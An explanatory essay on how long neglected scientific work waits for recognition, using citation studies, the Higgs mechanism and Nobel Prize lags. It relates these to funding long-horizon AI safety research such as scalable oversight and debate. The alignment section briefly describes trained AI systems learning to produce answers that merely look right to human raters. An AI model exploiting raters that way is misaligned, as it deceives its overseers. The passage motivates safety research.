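# Delayed recognition in science and what it implies for long-horizon AI safety research

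## What is delayed recognition, and why does it matter for AI safety research?

Delayed recognition occurs when a contribution to science gets little attention for years after publication and much attention later. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* traces the debate about it to a 1970 essay by Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which. Garfield asked whether biologists would still have ignored Gregor Mendel's work on heredity if such an index had existed a century earlier. In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studies science by counting its publications, coined the name "sleeping beauty" for a paper whose citations stay low for a long time and then rise sharply.

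AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of their work concerns systems more capable than any that exist at the time, so nobody can quickly tell whether the work is good. Researchers could defend such work by pointing to neglected papers that later turned out to matter, but the strength of that defence depends on what had to happen before those papers were recognised.

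### Notice, confirmation and use

The word "recognition" is used for three different events. Colleagues notice a contribution when they read, discuss and refer to it. An experiment, observation or proof confirms it by showing that it is right. Someone uses it when they do something they could not have done without it, such as building a device or another theory.

Sometimes these follow one another within a few years, but often they do not. Osamu Shimomura's team first reported green fluorescent protein, a jellyfish protein that glows under ultraviolet light, in 1962, and described it more fully in a series of papers in the 1970s. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (Works in Progress, 2023) quotes Shimomura admitting that he knew of no use for it at the time. A use came in 1994, when Martin Chalfie and colleagues showed that the protein could serve as a marker inside living bacteria and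 worms. Cell biologists now use it routinely.

### The Higgs mechanism

The best-known long wait in modern physics ran from 1964, when the papers on the Higgs mechanism appeared, to 2013, when François Englert and Peter Higgs won the Nobel Prize for that work. Physicists did not neglect the work in the meantime, though the long gap makes it look as if they did.

Physicists describe forces in terms of particles that carry them. Around 1960, the most promising theories, called gauge theories, required these carriers to be massless, like the photon. The short range of the nuclear forces, however, seemed to require heavy carriers. One possible solution was spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which the lowest-energy state of a system lacks a symmetry that its equations have. But a theorem by Jeffrey Goldstone appeared to rule this out, because it implied that breaking a symmetry in this way creates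 massless particles without spin, which nobody had ever seen.

In 1964, three groups independently found that the two difficulties cancel in a gauge theory. Physics Today's *Englert and Higgs are awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics* (2013) explains that a massless carrier has two possible spin states and a massive one has three. The carrier absorbs the unwanted spinless particle, which becomes its third spin state, and so acquires mass. In the simplest version, one heavy spinless particle is left over, which physicists now call the Higgs boson.

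Physicists did not take up the idea at once. In his Nobel lecture, *Evading the Goldstone Theorem* (2013), Peter Higgs recalled that a journal rejected the second of his two 1964 papers, and that theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reportedly saw no relevance in it to their subject. Those who proposed the idea expected it to explain the strong nuclear force, which it did not. In 1967, Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam found the right application in a theory uniting electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force. Even so, Weinberg's paper gathered only a couple of journal citations in its first few years, according to ICTP (2017), the theoretical physics centre in Trieste.

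In 1971, Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman showed that theories of this kind are renormalisable, meaning that physicists can remove the infinities that turn up in the calculations and get definite predictions. According to Ellis, Gaillard and Nanopoulos (2015), in *An Updated Historical Profile of the Higgs Boson*, particle physicists had largely ignored this line of work until then, but it joined the mainstream very quickly afterwards. By 1976 Weinberg's paper was the most cited in high-energy physics. The mathematical proof was enough to make the theory worth a physicist's time, even though nobody had seen the boson or had any idea how heavy it was.

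It took about seven years for the idea to attract attention and forty-eight for experiments to confirm it, though physicists used it constantly for most of those forty-eight years. In 1975 Ellis and colleagues worked out how the boson would decay and how experiments might produce it, but wrote that "we do not want to encourage big experimental searches for the Higgs boson". Weinberg, Salam and Sheldon Glashow received the Nobel Prize in 1979 for a theory that included the mechanism, thirty-three years before anyone found the particle. In *On the origins and the historical roots of the Higgs boson*, Barth, Marx and colleagues (2014) searched a citation database and found 7,623 papers on the boson published between 1974 and August 2013. Among works published up to 1990, the one those papers cited most was *The Higgs Hunter's Guide*, a manual for finding the boson that came out in 1990, twenty-two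 years before the discovery.

Confirmation came in stages. Experimenters found weak neutral currents, an effect the unified theory had predicted, in 1973, and the heavy carriers of the weak force in 1983. Both findings supported the theory but did not settle whether the boson existed. Experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider settled that in July 2012, and the prize followed the next year. In his *Banquet speech* (2013), Higgs attributed the long gap largely to the difficulty of the experiments, which had taken more than thirty years of work on accelerators, detectors and software. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues found in *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) that gaps between discovery and prize have grown in physics, chemistry and medicine. But a long gap alone does not show that anyone overlooked the work.

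### What citations record

Most of the numbers on delayed recognition come from citations. A citation is a reference in one paper to another, and a paper's citation history is the number of citations it receives each year after publication.

A typical paper's citation history is short. *Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) studied English-language papers in the Web of Science, a large bibliographic database, concentrating on the most cited tenth. In most fields, yearly citations peaked two to seven years after publication and then declined, in most cases roughly exponentially. The peak has also come sooner over the decades. Attention lasts longer in some fields. In astronomy, *Bibliometric benchmarking across astronomy journals* (2025) finds that attention grows fastest in the first two to four years but does not level off until ten or twelve, and warns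 that measuring citations over a very short period can understate a paper's eventual influence.

A citation shows, at a minimum, that another author had the paper in mind and found it worth mentioning. *The changing role of cited papers over time* (2025) describes a literature that sorts the reasons for citing into scientific motives, such as acknowledging a result one has built on, and tactical ones. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* holds that scientists choose references mainly for their power to persuade readers. Either way, citations measure attention, and how much attention a paper gets may not match how true or useful it is.

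A high citation count is not a reliable sign that a finding is true. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from psychology, economics and general science journals whose experiments other teams had since repeated. The papers that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations than those that replicated. Once the failures were public, only 12% of new citations to the failed papers mentioned the problem. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample of 228 psychology papers and estimated that a published failure was associated with a 14% drop in citations over the following fourteen years, which is a real but modest correction for a finding that did not hold up.

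Publication in a journal doesn't confirm a result either. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of claims from 164 papers, and about half of the papers held up. These figures all come from the study of human behaviour, where effects are small and noisy, so they can't be assumed to hold in physics or computer science. But in any field, a paper can accumulate citations without anyone checking its results.

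Citation counts can also miss how useful a paper was. Ernst Ruska shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics for inventing the electron microscope, but Physics Today's *The Nobel Prize in Physics* (2019) found only 11 citations to his 1932 paper on it. The 1982 paper by the two physicists who shared the prize with him had 3,300. Part of the difference is that scientific publishing grew enormously between the two papers. Another part is what the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation, in which a result becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal components analysis, a way of reducing a large table of data to a few variables, looks like an extreme sleeping beauty because its citations took off only in 2002. But Works in Progress points out that every basic statistics course was teaching the method by then.

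The Higgs papers are a milder case of the same problem. Barth and colleagues collected 7,623 papers about the boson, and at most 421 of them, about one in eighteen, cited any one of the 1964 papers. A citation history can therefore date only roughly when other researchers noticed a paper, and it can't date when the work was confirmed or used, which are the events that matter most for AI safety.

### Alignment, and research that has to wait for its test

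Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. During training, the system produces outputs, some signal scores them, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The system learns whatever earns a high score, which may not be what anyone wanted. If people do the scoring, training favours answers that look right to them, and a wrong answer scores as well as a correct one when they cannot see its flaw.

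This gets worse as systems improve. A person can check a summary of a short article by reading the article, but if they approve a long proof or a large program that they cannot follow, developers learn little from the approval. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check unaided. In one proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The hope is that the judge will recognise an error they could not have found alone once one of the systems points it out.

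Suppose a researcher has this idea when the best available systems are worse than the researcher at the task in question. The researcher can check the systems' work directly, so the method can't be tested in the situation it is meant for. If the judge reaches the right answers, that may be because the systems were too weak to construct a misleading argument. If the judge reaches the wrong ones, the systems may have been too weak to spot the flaw and explain it. Neither result is much evidence of how the method would work with a system more capable than its supervisor.

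Researchers can run stand-in experiments in which laypeople judge answers to questions that experts can already answer, so that the gap in ability is real and someone can still check the results. These experiments are informative, but they show how well laypeople do with help on problems that experts can solve. They leave open the researcher's original question of whether experts would do as well on problems that no person can solve.

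Long-horizon safety research is AI safety research whose results can be tested or used only with systems more capable than those that exist when the research is done. Scalable oversight often qualifies. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what idealised agents are and how they reason and decide, may also qualify if its theorems apply only to systems much closer to the ideal than today's. Much other safety research can be tested on current systems, such as research on whether users can talk a particular chatbot out of its refusals.

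The Higgs boson is a similar case, because the idea existed before there was any means of testing it. François Englert, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Physics, told Physics Today that even after Weinberg's theory of 1967 "a search would still have been premature".

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Funders and employers still have to choose what to fund and whom to hire. A grant usually runs for a few years, and a hiring panel has only the candidate's work to date. Citations provide some of the missing evidence, and Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, note their growing role in hiring, promotion, tenure and funding decisions. But a panel may have to decide before any method can show what the work is worth.

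A committee judging Weinberg's 1967 paper in 1970 on its record alone would have found a couple of citations, no experimental support, and a central mathematical claim, that the infinities would cancel, that was still a conjecture. Many other papers from the same year had equally few citations and conjectures of their own, and most of them have since been forgotten. A committee that treats a lack of citations as a bad sign will therefore usually be right. In psychology, for instance, *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40% of articles collect five citations or fewer in their first three years, and that very few articles become highly cited after the usual measuring period has passed.

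While a paper is neglected, it is hard to tell whether it is ahead of its time or has no value, because colleagues aren't citing it, no experiment bears on it, and nobody has used it. Its author can say that the world will catch up, but anyone with a neglected paper can say the same. In long-horizon safety research, critics can't prove their case either, because the test would require a system that nobody has built. A funder who rejects the work may lose a method that developers will later need, perhaps at short notice, while one who supports it may pay able people for years to refine something that was never going to work.

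## How often does ignored work turn out to matter, and how long does it wait?

Funders would like to know how likely a neglected paper is to prove important later. Citation researchers have tried to estimate this for decades, and they seem to disagree. Some have called delayed recognition a myth, while others say it isn't unusual. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define it, so this section gives the definitions before the results.

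The starting point of the search also matters. A researcher can start with ignored papers and count how many later became important, or start with important papers and count how many were once ignored. A funder needs to know what happens to ignored papers in general. Many of the famous examples come from searches among important papers, and no number of those examples can show how often ignored papers become important.

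### Thresholds for neglect and success

Garfield (1990), in *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy*, proposed a numerical test to replace anecdotes. A paper passed if it had ten or fewer citations at age ten and at least ten times as many at age twenty. But Garfield worded the limit in two ways, first as ten citations and later as ten citations per year. By most standards, only a paper under the first limit has been neglected. The examples in the essay fit only the yearly version. One of them, a 1948 paper on the receptors through which adrenaline acts, averaged eight citations a year in its first decade, or about eighty in total.

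Only about 20 of the 750 most cited papers in the Science Citation Index between 1945 and 1988, or just under 3%, had started slowly, even on a generous definition of neglect. Each of the 750 had more than 1,300 citations, so the list excludes slow starters that never took off and can't be used to estimate how often a slow starter succeeds.

van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, searched a database of about 20 million articles, successful or not, and described them by three quantities. The length of sleep is the number of years for which an article draws little attention. The depth of sleep is its average number of citations per year over that time. van Raan called a sleep deep if the average was at most one, and less deep if it was between one and two. The awakening intensity is the number of citations in the four years after the sleep ends. Citations by an article's own authors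 didn't count.

Van Raan counted citations to articles published in 1988 over their first ten years, up to 1997, and then over the next four. Of about 1,000,000 articles, 48 deep sleepers and 311 lighter sleepers, together about one article in 2,800, drew more than 20 citations in those four years. Most of these drew 21 to 30, or roughly six or seven a year, and only two passed 50.

From searches like this one, covering sleeps of five to ten years, van Raan derived a formula for the number of sleeping beauties, N:

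N ∝ s^(−2.7) × d^(2.5) × w^(−6.6)

Here s is the length of the sleep, d is the citations received during it, w is the awakening intensity, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Doubling the length of the sleep, with the other two quantities fixed, divides N by 2^2.7, or about 6.5, so long sleeps are uncommon among late successes. Doubling the citations during the sleep multiplies N by about 5.7, so papers cited more during their sleep make up most of the late successes. Doubling the awakening intensity divides N by about 97, so strong awakenings are far rarer than long sleeps.

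van Raan took the results to mean that a deep sleeper's chance of waking falls the longer it sleeps. The formula can't show this, because N counts the papers that woke and leaves out those still asleep. Suppose that 1,000 papers sleep for five years and 10 of them then wake, while 100 papers sleep for ten years and 2 of them wake. The count has fallen from 10 to 2, but the chance of waking has doubled, from 1% to 2%. To find the real chance, one would have to divide by the number of papers that had slept just as long and just as deeply, and that number isn't in the formula.

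### The beauty coefficient

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Van Raan counts a paper with 21 citations after its sleep as a sleeping beauty, but not one with 20. In 2015 Ke and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no thresholds, the beauty coefficient, or B. To calculate it, they compare a paper's citation history with a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in the year it was cited most.

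Write c(t) for the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, and let m be the year in which this number is highest. The straight line is then

L(t) = c(0) + [c(m) − c(0)] × t / m

For each year up to the peak, one takes the gap between the line and the actual count and divides it by the actual count, or by 1 if the paper had no citations that year. B is the sum of the results:

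B = Σ [L(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t)), for t = 0, 1, …, m

For a paper with no citations in its first calendar year and a peak of 20 in year 10, the line rises by two citations a year. Each year's gap below the line is divided by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, and B is the sum of the results. If nobody cites the paper before year 10, the gaps in years 1 to 9 are 2, 4, 6, up to 18, and B is 90. If the paper instead gets 4 citations in each of those nine years, the gaps run from −2 to 14 and add up to 54, which divided by 4 gives a B of 13.5. B is 0 if citations follow the line and negative if they stay above it.

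Because of the division, B falls sharply as early citations increase. One citation a year in years 1 to 9 lowers B only from 90 to 81, but four a year lower it to 13.5. A few researchers who regularly cite a paper can therefore keep it from looking like a sleeping beauty, even if everyone else ignores it.

When a paper has no citations before its peak, the sum simplifies to c(m) × (m − 1) / 2. A peak of 20 citations in year 10 gives 90, and so does a peak of 10 citations in year 19. Readers therefore can't tell from B alone how much of a paper's score comes from a long wait and how much from a high peak. B also ignores citations after the peak.

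Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year in which the citation history lies farthest from the line. The distance is

D(t) = |[c(m) − c(0)] × t − m × c(t) + m × c(0)| / √([c(m) − c(0)]² + m²)

The part under the square root is the same for every year, so the awakening year is the one with the largest gap. In both examples with a late jump, that is year 9, the last year before the jump.

Ke and colleagues checked their measure against a list of twelve "revived classics" in physics that another researcher had picked out using fixed thresholds. Six were in their top ten, and the other six also had very high values, so the choice of definition makes little difference for the most extreme cases.

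The choice of measure matters more for milder cases of delayed recognition. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, applied all three measures to Garfield's own 1980 essay on delayed recognition. The essay fails Garfield's test because its citations never came close to a tenfold rise. It had 21 by 1990, 16 of them from Garfield's later writings. Without self-citations, which van Raan's method excludes, it had 10 citations in its first 25 years and then 20 in the four years from 2007. Mir and Ausloos count that as a sleeping beauty, although the lowest class in van Raan's own counts began at 21. The essay's beauty coefficient (B) is about 145 or 160, depending on which of two equally high citation peaks is used.

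### Twenty-two million papers, and the part played by chance

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers in the Web of Science and about 385,000 in American Physical Society journals. Most papers had low values, and the highest was 11,600. They found a continuous range from mild to extreme delays, with no gap or bump that would separate sleeping beauties from ordinary papers.

Older papers have had more time to build up a high B, but Ke and colleagues found that the distribution kept its shape when they counted only papers whose yearly citations had already fallen well below their peak. These were nearly 90% of the papers, and waiting longer would probably not change their B.

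A late rise in citations could also be luck. If citations arrived at random, some papers would get few early on and many later without anyone having overlooked them. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, used a mathematical model of random citation that produced moderate sleeping beauties but not the extreme ones, which lie dormant for a long time and then burst into activity. Burrell suggested that this could be because the model was designed for small, uniform sets of papers and might not fit science as a whole, or because the extreme papers really were special. Burrell found the second explanation more satisfying.

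Ke and colleagues approached the same problem with two null models, deliberately simple processes that researchers compare with the real record, and ran both on the physics papers only. In one, they repeatedly swapped the targets of randomly chosen pairs of real citations. Each paper kept its total number of citations, and no paper could cite a later one. The highest B after the shuffling was 30, while a 1951 paper on magnetic materials had a B of 1,722 in the real data.

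The other null model was preferential attachment, in which new papers tend to cite papers that already have many citations. Researchers often use it to explain why a few papers end up with so many. Citation counts in this model rose slowly, but the range of B was again much narrower than in the real record and had a clear upper limit.

So neither luck nor the tendency of popular papers to attract more citations seems enough to explain the extreme cases. That doesn't show that those papers were better than the ones that stayed ignored, since something other than quality, luck or popularity could explain the difference. Some delayed papers appear in both Burrell's model and the shuffled physics record, so a moderate case, such as a paper with a B of 20 or 30, may reflect only an uneven run of citations.

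### Rare, or not exceptional?

Glänzel and Garfield made the best-known sceptical case in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004), when Garfield had been writing about the phenomenon for more than thirty years. They concluded that scientists normally cite nearly all significant research well within three to five years of publication, and that exceptions exist but are very few.

The 2004 article summarises a larger analysis, *Better Late Than Never?* (Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, 2003), which followed about 450,000 papers from 1980 until 2000. It counted a paper as neglected if it had at most one citation in its first three years, and as a later success if it then collected at least 50 citations and ten times the average for its journal. Sixty papers met both conditions, or 1.3 in every 10,000. The 2004 article mistakenly describes these sixty as rarely cited for five years. When the 2003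 analysis used a five-year period, with at most two citations allowed, only 16 papers qualified.

Even some of those few may not have been neglected. One paper that Glänzel and colleagues examined individually, on judging whether a statistical model fits psychological data, had few early citations in their natural sciences database. But it had been cited frequently since 1981 in the matching social sciences database.

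Raw counts are also hard to compare across fields, because researchers in some fields cite far more than in others. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* (Bornmann, Ye and Ye, 2018) corrects for this by dividing each paper's citations in a given year by the average for its field. It then looks for papers that stayed below 0.4 times the average until a late peak of more than 1.6 times the average. Even with this modest threshold for the peak, only 315 of 5.4 million articles from 1980 to 1990 qualified. By comparison, 2,130 were "hot papers", which peaked early at more than twice the average and then faded.

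| Study | Articles searched | Early neglect | Later success | Found | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues | 450,000 from 1980 | At most 1 citation in 3 years | At least 50 citations and 10 times the journal average by 2000 | 60 | 1.3 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | The same | At most 2 citations in 5 years | The same | 16 | 0.4 |
| van Raan | 1,000,000 from 1988 | At most 1 citation a year for 10 years | More than 20 citations in the next 4 years | 48 | 0.5 |
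| van Raan | The same | 1 to 2 citations a year for 10 years | The same | 311 | 3.1 |
| Bornmann and colleagues | 5.4 million from 1980–1990 | Below 0.4 times the field average | Late peak above 1.6 times the field average | 315 | 0.6 |

The definitions differ a good deal, but none of the searches found more than about 3 papers in 10,000. Ke and colleagues argued that sleeping beauties aren't a separate kind of paper, because delay comes in every degree. This is consistent with extreme delays being rare, just as people over two metres are rare even though there is no particular height at which people start being tall.

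A paper does not need a long delay to rank high on B. The top 1% of papers in the Web of Science, more than 200,000 of them, have a B of at least 33.2. A paper that gets no citations for nine years and then eight in year 10, its best year, has a B of 36, which puts it in that group. Few people would call that an important discovery that the world had missed. Delayed recognition is not exceptional if papers like this count, but it is very rare if the definition requires a long wait followed by a large success.

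Ke and colleagues set no cut-off for what counts as a sleeping beauty in their 2015 study, so it gives no estimate of how common they are. They discuss a top 1%, but that group contains 1% of the papers by definition. Popular accounts sometimes treat the results as a new estimate anyway. Works in Progress puts van Raan's earlier share at about 0.01% of papers and reports that the 2015 study raised it at least a hundredfold, which would make it 1% or more.

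Searches that start with successful papers give a much higher figure. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*, calculated B for 733,648 physics papers and found that 33% of the highly cited ones had faced significant delays, while papers with few citations rarely had. They don't state what value of B counts as significant. The comparison is also biased because B grows with the height of a paper's citation peak, so highly cited papers would score higher even if they waited no longer than others. If two papers go uncited until year 10, when one peaks at 20 citations and the other at 200, their B values are 90 and 900.

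Tao and colleagues conclude that most high-impact research faces delayed recognition, but their own figure is only one third. Garfield found it in less than 3% of the most cited papers from an earlier period. The share of important papers that started slowly depends heavily on the cutoff used, and neither figure gives the odds that a paper being ignored now will turn out to matter.

### How long the wait lasts

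Among papers that wake, short waits are much more common than long ones. Van Raan's formula gives about 6.5 times as many sleeping beauties with five-year sleeps as with ten-year sleeps, for the same depth of sleep and awakening intensity. But his data began in 1980 and his search stopped at ten-year sleeps, so the formula can't reliably estimate how common fifty-year waits are.

Waits of that length do occur. Ke and colleagues list the fifteen papers with the highest B in all of science, and the time from publication to awakening ranges from 46 to 101 years, with a median of 67. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces ranks first and awoke in 2002. The second is a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, which awoke in 2007. The list also includes the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was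 incomplete. It awoke in 1994. Karl Pearson's paper has the longest wait, but its place in statistics courses shows that work can be in use while it is rarely cited.

These fifteen papers are not typical, because the measure used to rank them favors long waits. Citations to thirteen of them began to rise sharply between 1994 and 2007, near the end of the data, which stop in 2011. The list could not include a paper from 1990 that becomes important only in 2050, after a sixty-year wait.

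The same problem affects averages. Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021), in *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, measured the time between each sleeping beauty and its prince, the later paper whose citation draws attention to it. As they extended their data in five-year steps, the average gap grew each time, from 16.0 years to 27.9, and stayed at about half the length of the dataset. The 28-year average therefore partly reflects how far back the database goes, and it would probably be longer with another thirty years of records.

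This also weakens the sceptics' case somewhat. Glänzel and colleagues stopped counting citations twenty years after publication. At that age, all fifteen papers on Ke and colleagues' list were still decades from recognition, so a twenty-year study would have counted them as failures. But fifteen is very few among 22 million papers, and a longer follow-up would have to find a great many more such cases to show that late success is common.

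### The papers that never wake

Survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the cases that succeeded, is a particular danger here because a paper becomes a famous example of neglect only once people have stopped neglecting it. Historians write about Mendel but not about the papers from the 1860s that scientists ignored then and still ignore.

Studies of larger databases can still leave out papers that were never cited. Ke and colleagues had Web of Science data on 35.2 million papers but analysed only those with at least one citation. That excluded 12.8 million, more than a third, though some of these were recent and may have been cited since. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) uses the same coefficient with the same restriction. The restriction is reasonable for studying the shape of citation histories, since a paper without citations has no peak to measure,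 but it means the distribution of B doesn't give the odds that an ignored paper will later be recognised.

Glänzel and colleagues come closest to giving the odds that ignored work will later matter, because they followed every paper from 1980 in their database, including those that stayed ignored. By 2000, 21.5% of the papers still had no citations, and 25% had more than 15. Only 0.3% of the papers that were still uncited at the end of 1984 had passed 15 citations. A paper that went uncited for that long was therefore about eighty times less likely than the average paper to reach even this modest level.

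Papers that were first cited late usually received few citations overall. Those first cited six years after publication ended up with about 10% as many citations as those cited immediately. Part of the gap exists because they had fewer years left to collect citations, but adjusting for that raises the figure only to 14%. If delay merely postponed the citations a paper would normally receive, the adjustment should have closed most of the gap.

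These figures also give a rough upper limit on a chance that van Raan's formula leaves out, which is the chance that an article in deep sleep for ten years would wake by drawing more than 20 citations in the next four. If about a fifth of the million articles from 1988 went uncited for twenty years, as in the 1980 data, then more than 200,000 were in deep sleep for their first ten years and never woke. Only 48 deep sleepers woke, so on that assumption the chance was less than one in 4,000. The real chance was lower, because the 200,000 leaves out the many deep sleepers that had a few citations.

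How long papers wait for their first citation varies by field. Among papers that were cited at all, more than 90% in biomedical research received their first citation within five years, compared with just under 80% in mathematics. About a third of the mathematics papers were never cited during the study period, compared with 13% in biomedicine. Glänzel and colleagues recommend waiting more than three years before judging theoretical work, especially in mathematics. Five years without a citation is weaker evidence that a theorem is unimportant than that a clinical finding is, though late success was an exception in every field they examined.

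Some of the papers that never attracted attention may have contained correct and useful results that nobody came back to, or that someone else later rediscovered independently. These look the same in citation data as papers with nothing useful in them. The 0.3% is the share of ignored papers that scientists later took up, and the share that deserved it could be larger. Nobody knows whether it is, or by how much, because finding out would require experts to read and judge a large random sample of forgotten papers.

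### The Mendel syndrome

van Raan's interest in the subject was partly practical. When his institute assessed researchers by their citations, some of them objected that their papers were ahead of their time and that colleagues would catch up later. He called this the Mendel syndrome, after the thirty-four years that Mendel's work on heredity had to wait, and argued that assessors needed data on sleeping beauties in order to answer such claims. The comparison may not even suit Mendel. As Costas, van Leeuwen and van Raan (2011), in *The "Mendel syndrome" in science*, note, there is some doubt about whether his paper was really a case of delayed recognition.

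Of the papers from 1980 that went uncited for their first five years, about 3 in 1,000 had more than 15 citations fifteen years later. If 1,000 researchers with similarly uncited papers all say they are ahead of their time, a panel can give that claim no weight unless a researcher has a reason that most of the others could not give.

The odds may be better than three in a thousand if there is a specific reason to think a paper is ahead of its time. The uncited papers from 1980 include many routine reports that even their authors would not have described that way. Papers whose authors did see them that way could have done better than the rest, but none of these studies recorded what authors believed. A panel can start from the base rate and adjust it if it learns something specific about the paper.

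Hiring panels judge people, however, so a whole record of delayed papers matters more to them than a single one. Costas and colleagues looked for researchers whose work as a whole seemed to be recognized late. They collected the 1994 to 2004 publications of 1,064 scientists at the Spanish National Research Council, in biology and biomedicine, materials science and natural resources. They called a paper delayed if it reached half of its citations only after 75% of the papers in its field had reached half of theirs. This definition doesn't require a paper to be successful, so it covers far more papers than van Raan's. Between 13% and 20% of the cited papers counted as delayed, depending on the area.

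About 12% of the scientists had an unusually large share of delayed papers. When Costas and colleagues extended the citation count by four years, to 2008, these scientists still had lower impact, after adjusting for field, than researchers whose papers followed the normal pattern. If they had been ahead of their time, their citation rates should have overtaken those of their colleagues once the slow papers had had time to gather citations. In two of the three areas, none of the top-performing scientists belonged to the delayed group, and in materials science only 6% did.

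The test is limited. Even the oldest papers had only fifteen years to collect citations, so a scientist whose work needed thirty would have looked like an ordinary weak performer. Citations also helped decide who counted as a top performer, which put scientists with slow papers at a disadvantage. But the result counts against the idea that assessors regularly undervalue good scientists because their work takes a few years longer than usual to catch on.

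Scientists whose papers succeeded late had seldom had all their work ignored. Glänzel and colleagues took fifteen of their sixty papers and examined what else each paper's authors had published between 1980 and 1990. Most had at least a few other successful papers, nearly all of which had drawn citations at the usual speed. An assessor who looked at ten years of their work could have seen that they were good scientists without noticing the neglected paper. A 1980 study of why gallium nitride glows yellow was one of the exceptions. It attracted almost no citations until 1992, and its authors had no other paper of note in that decade.

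## What do the long waits for Nobel Prizes show?

Very few papers that colleagues ignore for decades later succeed, yet Nobel Prize winners now commonly wait twenty or thirty years for the prize. This wait, called the Nobel lag, runs from the publication of the work to the committee's decision. Other scientists may have judged the work's value long before then, so the lag may overstate how long science takes to see what a discovery is worth.

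### How fast the lag has grown

Becattini and colleagues took the dates of prizes and prize-winning work from the Nobel Foundation's website. Where the site left the date of the work unclear, they went through the laureate's publications and picked the most relevant one. They then fitted a curve to each field:

Δ(t) = c × exp(αt)

Here Δ is the lag in years for a prize awarded in year t, c is a constant and α is the yearly growth rate. The rate was 0.012 for physics and 0.008 for both chemistry and medicine. The lag doubles every ln 2 / α years, which is about 58 years in physics and about 87 in the other two fields.

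They grouped the prizes by the year of the award. Grouping them by the year of the discovery would have made the lag seem to shrink, because recent discoveries that will win only after a long wait are not yet in the data.

The shift from quick prizes to slow ones is large in all three fields:

| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
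|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

A 2023 *Nature* analysis, which appears in Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, found that the average wait for a Nobel Prize had nearly doubled in sixty years. In the decade before the analysis, the average was 30 years in chemistry, the longest of the three fields, and 26 in medicine, the shortest.

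Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends*, from 2024, gives much lower averages of 20 years for physics and medicine and 21 for chemistry. It counts from the earliest key research, which if anything should make the waits longer. The averages are lower because they cover the whole history of the prizes, including the decades when most physics prizes came within ten years of the discovery, so they are a poor guide to how long today's winners waited.

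Most of the prizes since then were also for old work. In the table below, the dates for 2025 come from The Japan Times and those for the 2026 chemistry prize from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026).

| Prize | Work honoured | Date of the key work | Years to the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 physics | Artificial neural networks | 1982–1985 | 39–42 |
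| 2024 chemistry | Design of new proteins; AlphaFold | 2003; 2020 | 21; 4 |
| 2024 medicine | MicroRNA, small molecules that regulate genes | 1993 | 31 |
| 2025 physics | Quantum effects in systems large enough to see | Mid-1980s | About 40 |
| 2025 chemistry | Metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials | 1980s to early 2000s | About 20–40 |
| 2025 medicine | How the immune system avoids attacking the body | 1995 to early 2000s | About 20–30 |
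| 2026 physics | High-energy neutrinos from space | 1988 proposal; 2013 discovery | 38; 13 |
| 2026 chemistry | Reactions that favour one of two mirror-image molecules | 1986–2003 | 23–40 |
| 2026 medicine | Optogenetics, the control of cells with light | Early 2000s | About 20 |

The shortest wait was four years, for the prize-winning version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier waited eight years for their 2020 chemistry prize for CRISPR–Cas9, a tool for editing genes. Other laboratories could try both tools almost immediately, so nobody had to wait for a new instrument to find out whether they worked.

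### Francis Halzen and the ice at the South Pole

The 2026 physics prize has two dates in the table because its lag depends heavily on where one starts counting. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything, but very occasionally one hits an atomic nucleus, and in water or ice the collision can produce a flash of blue light. Physicists can therefore look for neutrinos by placing light sensors throughout a large volume of clear water or ice. So few high-energy neutrinos reach Earth from beyond the solar system that the volume has to be enormous.

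In 1960, the Soviet physicist Moisey Markov proposed putting detectors in an underground lake or deep in the ocean. Fattaruso (2026), in *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics*, traces the idea behind the prize to this period. But Markov was mainly interested in neutrinos that form in the Earth's atmosphere, so *The contribution of Soviet scientists to the emergence of high-energy neutrino astrophysics* (2026) calls his proposal a predecessor of the later telescopes rather than a ready-made plan for one.

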